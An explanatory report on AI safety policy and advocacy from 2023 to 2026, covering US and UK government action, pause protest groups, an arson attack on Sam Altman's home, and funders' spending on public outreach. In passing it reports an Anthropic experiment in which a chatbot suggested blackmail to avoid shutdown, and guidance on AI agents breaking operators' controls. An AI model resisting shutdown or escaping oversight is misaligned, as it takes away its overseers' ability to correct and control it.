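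Some of the order's content reappeared in state law after the order ended. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of models above that threshold must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws came two years after the burst of attention in 2023, so state legislators can't simply have been reacting to ChatGPT.

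The institutes have lasted better than their changing names suggest. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and his officials now say "super intelligence". By October the standards agency NIST had a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in place of the 2023 institute. With two security agencies, NSA and CISA, the center wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and break their operators' controls. In 2022 such incidents worried specialists, but hardly any officials would have written guidance on them.

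The American government still relied on promises, however. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. All except xAI had joined the 2023 commitments by September of that year. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings of both. The companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text stated that parts of it might later become law.

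Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). Despite its stated aim, the force used its first meeting to commission a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It also asked Emil Michael, one of its members, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Public opinion seems to have mattered, since Rugaber and colleagues say the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears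 about AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, helped bring about the next round of action. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He quoted a letter from the institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the letter, the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham said the institute, talks with AI companies and conversations with other leaders had prompted his intervention, and he credited Sunak with founding the institute.

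This is unusually direct evidence about why a government moved, and it favours working quietly with governments over campaigning in public. It should be discounted somewhat, because a prime minister would rather cite expert advice than admit to following the polls. Burnham also had a recent shock to respond to, as the government suspected that AI tools had enabled an attack on its work and pensions department the week before. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

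Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The government also promised another £500 million for testing advanced models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. For now, Burnham is asking the companies to be transparent and offering the institute's help in testing their models, with no penalty for those that refuse.

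## Who founded the protest movements, and what have they achieved?

People in or close to the AI safety community founded the first groups to protest against AGI and have run them on very little money. PauseAI's British branch began in 2023 with a two-person protest, and about a thousand people joined its march in November 2026. No government or leading AI company has agreed to the pause these groups want, and there is little direct evidence that protests have changed policy.

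### Who runs PauseAI?

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter inspired the name, and the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI has been a Dutch charity since February 2024, and its *Legal Information* states its goal as mitigating "the most catastrophic risks of AI". It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI.

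By its own account, PauseAI ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years, or about $200,000 a year for a network in more than 15 countries. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October.

PauseAI's leaders think experts have already convinced some politicians, who still do nothing because no voters are pressing them. They want to build a constituency, a group of people organised enough around an issue to reward or punish politicians over it. Their main example of a convinced politician who needs this pressure is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament. They say she agreed with them at a conference they held in Brussels in February 2026, but asked for more public support.

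The marches are meant to show politicians how many people care, and members also lobby. At PauseCon 2026, a PauseAI conference, participants made signs, protested and trained for meetings with politicians. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one participant admired local organisers who recruited at festivals and kept going back to their representatives, and found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected.

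Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a PhD at Oxford, leads the British group, and Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the American one, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation from the international group, which withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US in 2026. In the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one commenter thought Elmore sometimes judged people publicly without giving enough reasons to persuade a neutral reader. Another expected the public to be far angrier than Elmore once it understood what AI researchers were planning.

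Both national groups have had trouble raising money. Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions for an effective altruist "donation election". PauseAI US ranked well but won none of the election money, although some readers donated separately. She no longer thought trying to convince effective altruists was worth her energy. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, that group had funding only until the end of June 2026. This surprised one reader, who had just learned how well the group was doing with members of Parliament.

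### What do the other groups want?

Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Guido Reichstadter, one of its founders, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. The protesters asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if every other developer paused too. This demand is narrower than PauseAI's and avoids a common objection, because no company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. In the game Katja Grace described in 2022, each side's best choice is to do what the other does, so a promise like this could move both sides from building to holding off. But the companies would still need a way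 to check that everyone had stopped.

QuitGPT is a consumer boycott. Its organisers say in *Bleeding the Future* that it inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT, though they don't explain how they counted. They object to OpenAI's influence on politics, and now also ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors. More than 50 organisations have joined that campaign, including the climate group Sunrise Movement. Senator Ed Markey has signed the campaign's pledge.

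The newest large campaign came mostly from outside the AI safety community. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The campaign calls for a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner, alongside the Women's March and National Nurses United. The page also quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans, so a coalition built largely on other concerns was using the extinction message too.

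### Is "Pause AI" a good slogan?

Elmore and the YouTuber Rob Miles attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. The protesters objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, the numbers needed to run a trained model. Miles carried a sign that said "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. That autumn the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought the two together to discuss protests and published the conversation as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

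Elmore argued that people who see the words "Pause AI" learn that some people consider AI dangerous and that not building it is an option, rather than thinking about how a pause would work. She also wanted developers to have to show that AI was safe before continuing, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous.

Miles felt it was almost dishonest to shout for any particular policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. He also worried that people would take the slogan to mean stopping all AI, including narrow systems that could improve or save many lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause both development and deployment, and that most people would accept a delay in exchange for more safety. So they disagreed about substance as well as wording. Miles thought that most AI was good and that society could correct its faults as they appeared, as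 it does with other technologies. He made an exception for AGI, which might pursue its own goals instead of giving people more of what they want.

He therefore wanted campaigners to keep AGI separate from older complaints about technology. If they give three arguments, he said, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to win. Elmore accepted that this happens in debates but wasn't sure it happens in campaigns, where different people may support a pause for different reasons.

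Her experience gives some support to Miles's fear of being misread. She had thought "Meta, don't share your model weights" was a simple message, but many people misunderstood it, and someone on Twitter implied that it was racist towards foreign companies. She concluded that campaigners should give critics fewer details to seize on. "Pause AI" contains fewer such details than a slogan about weights, but it also leaves more room for people to disagree later about what they supported.

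Miles also feared that campaigning could harm campaigners' own thinking. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. In his view, someone who frames a claim to persuade others may forget why they framed it that way and start to believe the distorted version. Elmore thought people could switch between careful thinking and politics, and said protesting was hardly a temptation, since it had been difficult and mostly no fun.

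By the end, Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause, but he still wasn't convinced that campaigning for one would help, because politics is unpredictable. One of Elmore's fellow organisers, by contrast, was unsure about a pause but more confident that campaigning for it was good. Miles also came to suspect that people who pride themselves on rationality were being irrational in refusing to consider advocacy seriously. He was glad somebody was doing advocacy, but still didn't want to do it himself.

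### How many people turn up?

Protests against advanced AI have grown but are still small. Transformer estimated the crowd outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

The biggest increase in interest came that September, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK within days. *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that campaigners went to Downing Street the same week, citing an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%.

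PauseAI held its largest march so far in London on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts turnout at around 1,000, and CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports nearly 1,000, mostly young people. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

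| Date | Protest | Reported turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, Google DeepMind, London | 2 |
| February 2026 | March in King's Cross, London | Hundreds |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march, London | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
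| 5 December 2026 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds |

The October walkout took place across 50 American cities and campuses, including San Francisco. If every site had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, but the San Francisco rally may not have been typical.

Signing up is much easier than marching. "Tens of thousands" of sign-ups means at least 20,000, so even a march of 1,000 had at most one participant for every 20 sign-ups. Still, PauseAI's largest protest before the summer had drawn 300 people by its own count, so its biggest crowd had roughly tripled.

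### Would a broader message draw bigger crowds?

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expected the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht worried that a movement built on those issues would drop extinction risk once legislators started bargaining. He also thought a badly run popular movement could damage the field's two main assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

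The two London marches offer a rough test of McCoy's prediction. Both went from the BBC to Downing Street, on Saturdays two weeks apart. The first, organised by PauseAI, called for a pause on the most advanced systems. The second, organised by the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the campaign group Pull The Plug, had a broader message. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage among its concerns. The broader march seems to have been no bigger than PauseAI's, and was probably smaller.

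This is weak evidence about which message works better, because PauseAI had just gained many new supporters and some people may not have wanted to march twice in a fortnight. But hundreds of people clearly will turn out for a pause. London also now has enough groups for each to argue only for what it believes. Miles had complained in 2023 that there were too few for that.

### Have the protests changed anything?

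Before September 2026, PauseAI's leaders argued that a movement has to exist before a sudden political opportunity arrives, much as Kingdon said of policy proposals. One came that autumn, and PauseAI UK was ready to accept new members. Ten weeks later it could fill a street. But its protests didn't create the opportunity. A warning from inside the industry did more for recruitment in a week than the protests had done in years. Miller told Foot that the group had grown fairly steadily for three years and that the message suddenly clicked when Coxon spoke.

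British ministers also credited insiders. On the day of PauseAI's September protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government needed to heed warnings from people at the forefront of developing AI. Nine days after the November march, Andy Burnham also credited insiders when he called for human control of AI. The march may have made it easier for him to speak, though nothing he said suggests so. Bricmont's request for public support is better evidence that politicians care about constituencies, but it comes from the group that wants to build one, and it doesn't show how large that constituency would have to be.

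### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones. The effect can be positive, if the radicals make the moderates look more reasonable, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. Herbert Haines, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as other Black activists became more radical.

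Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group in the same movement that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Although its description stayed the same, the moderate group seemed less radical by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

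Radical groups themselves usually lose support. In six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, people expressed less support for movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking highways.

A real campaign also provides some evidence. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This was a survey, so other news that week could have contributed.

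None of these studies concerned AI. The contrast with Stop AI can only help PauseAI if people can tell the two groups apart, and probably few people have heard of either. Their names are also easy to confuse. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, journalists questioned both groups, and the suspect's online posts linked him to PauseAI, the more moderate of the two.

### Does alarm about AI lead to violence?

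On 10 April 2026, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

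Transformer argued that the AI safety community had warned people about AI before building a movement that could turn their fear and anger into political action. In its view, frightened people are more likely to turn to violence if they see no other way to make a difference. Its main comparison was the climate movement, which warned the public of catastrophe for decades but led to fewer attacks on oil executives than one might expect.

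The opposite reading is that the alarm itself is dangerous. If a person believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone, burning down an executive's house can look like the lesser evil. In the 2023 dialogue, Elmore said people should rule out violence on principle because it is always so tempting to reason that way. The climate comparison doesn't fully answer this worry, since few climate campaigners say everyone alive could die within a decade. Careless language may add to the danger. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

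A case at Stop AI in November 2025 complicates both readings. The group said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies, according to Transformer. Deep involvement in an organised group hadn't kept him committed to nonviolence, but people who knew him noticed the change and acted on it. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home also had contact with an organised group, but posting in an open chat forum is a much weaker tie, and a volunteer moderator would have had little chance of noticing the kind of change a colleague might.

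People angry at executives can also turn violent without fearing human extinction. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 had nothing to do with AI, yet many people online celebrated the man accused of it. Strangers reacted similarly to the attack on Altman's house, joking about it approvingly. AI safety groups quickly condemned that attack, but most of the people cheering it had probably never heard of these groups.

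## How did funders and organisations change their spending?

PauseAI ran on about $200,000 a year, but some older AI safety organisations had millions, and after 2023 they spent more of it on books, videos and advertising. MIRI changed the most, ranking public communication and policy above research. The field as a whole probably changed less than its new visibility suggests, because large sums still went to technical research and behind-the-scenes work.

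### Why did MIRI turn away from research?

MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began its last big research push in 2017, which Nate Soares thought had "largely failed" by December 2020. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

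MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described its plan in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience and continue some research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* called broad public communication and policy change its "new top priority".

MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and the public had responded better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. However, MIRI's change of strategy is weak evidence that outreach works. Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", and MIRI chose it because every other plan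 it knew of looked even worse.

One staff member dissented in a note to the update. They thought MIRI's main strength beyond the short term was research. They wanted MIRI to give technical evidence to regulators, government science advisers and company decision makers instead of philosophical arguments to the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

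MIRI's total spending hardly changed. According to MIRI (2025), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it projected about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. The research budget also covers most of its governance work, such as drafting an international agreement, and MIRI now does little technical alignment research.

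### How well did MIRI's book do?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The lists rank books by their sales that week but don't give the number of copies sold. One user noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what being on the list really meant. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

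Some journalists called the book a must-read and others dismissed it. Its endorsers included former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI said in a fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that its staff found strangers more aware of the issue. Polls show no broad change in opinion. Pew's measure of concern about AI in daily life barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026, though it could easily miss a change in how people think about extinction.

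Despite the book's success, MIRI raised only $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought in December 2025, and $1.6 million of that was matching money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says 195 of its roughly 350 donors were new. Then, early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI had spent in 2025.

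In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinema showings and outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists things AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for, such as AI systems that escape their control. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign's film would persuade newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain how superintelligence could kill everyone. Another user thought the film would work on people who already distrust AI companies.

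### Did other organisations spend more on the public?

The Future of Life Institute had been running public campaigns since its first open letter in 2015, and it had far more money than MIRI. Its *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025. It spent $5.8 million of that, about an eighth, on marketing and communications, and $26.7 million on grants to other charities, some of which may also have funded public communication. Nearly all the institute's revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director, so the institute could pay for campaigns without persuading many other donors.

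In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started a campaign called Protect What's Human and said it could spend up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The first advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put spending in North Carolina at $1.2 million. The announcement was about jobs, families and children and did not mention extinction, so it would be misleading to count the whole $8 million as spending on warnings about existential risk.

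80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and has close ties to effective altruism, started a video programme in 2025. The organisation's budget more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, before it narrowed its main focus to AGI in early 2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) lists 50 staff, including four on the video team and seven on the podcast. That summer, the organisation advertised for a senior person to run video operations.

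| Organisation | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 2022: $5.4 million in total, with technical research as the main focus until about then | 2026 projection: about $8 million in total, including $3.2 million for outreach |
| 80,000 Hours, all work | 2022: $6.7 million, no dedicated video programme | 2024: $10.4 million; video programme from 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours, paid marketing | 2024: about $3 million | From 2025: about $1 million a year |
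| Future of Life Institute | 2025: $5.8 million on all marketing and communications | 2026: up to $8 million on one campaign |

There were also smaller changes that don't show up in budgets like these. The AI Policy Institute began in 2023 and commissioned polls that advocates could show to politicians. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety briefly employed John Sherman to lead its public engagement.

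### What did the largest funder do?

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was more sceptical of public communication. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI grants, defended its approach in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of AI safety institutes, chip export controls and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act. He thought public argument might be necessary but was only a small part of the work. He added that writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people he credited years before.

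Open Philanthropy did fund some public communication. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, found that it had granted $2.785 million to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI and other subjects. Other funders also supported such work, some of them before ChatGPT. The FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022, gave the same channel $400,000. Rob Miles received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder linked to effective altruism.

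Technical organisations could raise much more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes funding for a research nonprofit that planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The funding was over ten times what Open Philanthropy gave Rational Animations, but it came from several funders, and two cases aren't enough to estimate a ratio for the whole field.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously. Even $200 million over ten years would average $20 million a year, compared with about $9 million for MIRI's 2026 outreach budget and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 marketing combined. This rough comparison suggests that public communication had become a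 substantial activity but probably not the main one.

Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI could be a sign of change, since his fortune also funds Coefficient Giving. But MIRI named him personally as the donor, and MIRI also briefs officials and writes policy. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for the Inquirer's article.

### Why pay YouTubers?

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, found that few people watched its own videos. Its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

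Sponsorship gave ControlAI an audience but did not necessarily persuade people. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took many views of AI seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers had come for a science programme, and view counts don't measure how many of them changed their minds.

Other organisations pay creators to learn about the subject. The Frame Fellowship, co-founded by Akshyae Singh, brought about a dozen creators to the San Francisco Bay Area for eight weeks in early 2026. They included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. About 70% of the audience of one fellow, Janet Oganah, were women, and many of her viewers were in Britain, East Africa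 and the African diaspora. She thought these viewers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its programme for creators and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, the San Francisco workspace Mox proposed paying twenty people to make content full-time for three months. Mox justified the cost with an estimate that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

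### Is video good value for money?

The first long video from 80,000 Hours told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress quickly leads to disaster. The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, and had 8.9 million views by December 2025. The second video was about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had called itself "MechaHitler". That video cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views. 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* puts the cost per hour watched at $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second.

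These figures are far below the roughly $18 that 80,000 Hours spent for each hour people engaged with its content in 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable. The $18 also paid for career advice and a job board, and people can watch a video without paying much attention. The video team guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. On that basis, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. Its maker admitted in the comments that "we don't know how much impact we're having".

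Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, tried to compare channels by adjusting for quality. Their measure for each video is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" is a score for how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" for how well the video conveys an important message, and "alignment" for how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 300,000 views, with people watching a third of it on average. That makes one million viewer-minutes, or 100 per dollar. If a donor scores the audience at 4 and the other two at 1, the result is 400 per dollar, and an audience score of 12 raises it to 1,200. In the original analysis, Rational Animations got an audience score of 4 and Rob Miles got 12, partly because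 so many people in the field named Miles as an influence.

Chen and Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes through ordinary YouTube advertising, and about 10 if spent paying people the average global wage to watch videos. Some of the data behind their rankings were wrong. One creator replied that they had overstated his costs threefold and understated his short videos' viewing time about tenfold, and that the right numbers would raise his score from 18 to 389. He also said that people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% the analysis had assumed.

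*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* identifies a deeper problem that correct data would not fix, which is the use of viewing time as a proxy for action. One person might watch for an hour and do nothing, while another might watch for five minutes and write to a member of Congress. Chasing views can also change the message. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views, but that figure does not measure what viewers believed afterwards.

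Randomised experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's are a better way to test persuasion, but theirs recorded opinions just after people had read a few headlines. The Existential Risk Observatory tested Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and called the results "actually pretty good" in a comment on Bourgon's post. Yet nearly two years after that post, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication worked.

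80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and the campaigns generally met or exceeded its expectations. But in 2025 it looked at how many promising users they had brought in for the money, was disappointed, and cut its marketing budget by about two-thirds. Its goal was to find people who might change careers, so this doesn't show that advertising fails to move public opinion.

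## How plainly should people speak about AI risk?

Once AI safety organisations were paying to reach the public, they had to decide what to say. Some people want everyone who fears extinction to say so outright, while others prefer to talk about misuse and safety testing. They also disagree about whether to ally with people angry about jobs, children's safety or data centres. Legislators have responded better to blunt warnings than sceptics predicted, but messages about extinction do badly in tests of what moves the general public.

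### Is it lying to leave things out?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of misleading people. They had met many people who privately thought that AGI progress would stop in a saner world, but publicly backed something milder so that others would take them seriously. They called this lying for personal gain, because it leads listeners to false beliefs and brings the speaker influence.

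Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards, or stop, as its models become more dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that promoted the idea, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said people cited such endorsements when telling them they were a minority even within AI safety. Many of their colleagues felt limited by the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. The two answered that these colleagues themselves determined that range.

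Several readers agreed that experts should be open but rejected the word "lying". One pointed out that a person can campaign for cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. Gabe was not persuaded, and wrote in *On lies and liars* that the worst such reply he had received was that leaving things out can't be lying, because witnesses in court have to promise "the whole truth" separately.

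The same reader who mentioned nuclear weapons also gave rough numbers to show that many of the accused did not hold the view Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. The reader put the chance of doom at 35%. It would fall to 25% if a president ordered a pause in scaling up AI in 2024, to about 5% if a good regulator enforced something like scaling policies, and to 3% if the whole world stopped AI progress, including new chips, for at least ten years. The reader hadn't thought hard about these figures. But someone who believes anything like them and asks for a regulator isn't hiding a wish for a pause, because they expect the regulator to cut the risk by 30 points and the pause to cut it by only 10.

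Another reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* argued that AI experts should say they fear a catastrophe but shouldn't have to call for a pause. The commenter argued that scientists had helped by saying climate change was real, but that pressing them to endorse solutions such as shrinking the economy had done harm. This seems right for people who are unsure about a pause, though it doesn't excuse those who privately want one and imply that they don't.

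Some commenters thought that holding back was acceptable as long as people answered honestly when asked. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters had directly asked Jason Matheny of RAND what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, then recommended outside tests and better tracking of computing power. One commenter thought this misrepresented his real views, and another was disappointed but thought "lying" was a stretch. The answer may have been honest about timing, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but it gave Peters very little information about how dangerous AGI was.

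### Do mild claims lead to the wrong policies?

When advocates make mild claims, officials may act on them and adopt rules that don't address what the advocates fear most. One commenter, who had interviewed policy workers for a grant evaluation, guessed that most of those promoting rules against AI-designed bioweapons did fear bioweapons but feared an AI takeover more. If so, officials who could do something about a takeover were getting advice from people who thought one might come soon but didn't mention it. A rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus does little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

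The policy workers were cautious because of what the commenter called "poisoning the well". Newcomers to Washington get a meeting with congressional staff and make beginners' mistakes. The staff are polite but write them off. Six months later, an established group brings a similar proposal and finds that the staff already associate the idea with fools. The commenter thought this really happened, but suspected that so much caution was also keeping the Overton window from moving.

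Nate Soares returned to the subject in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), using the example of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill should have been slightly milder, but Soares thought it had been too mild. Senator Ted Cruz said AI regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance said it would protect established companies. Soares took these comments to mean that politicians saw AI regulation as rules for an ordinary industry. He didn't blame them, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would probably ask for more than annual reports.

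Soares admitted that the evidence fitted both readings. California's milder SB 53 became law three months after the essay, which slightly supports his friend's reading, but it is the kind of law Soares considered too weak.

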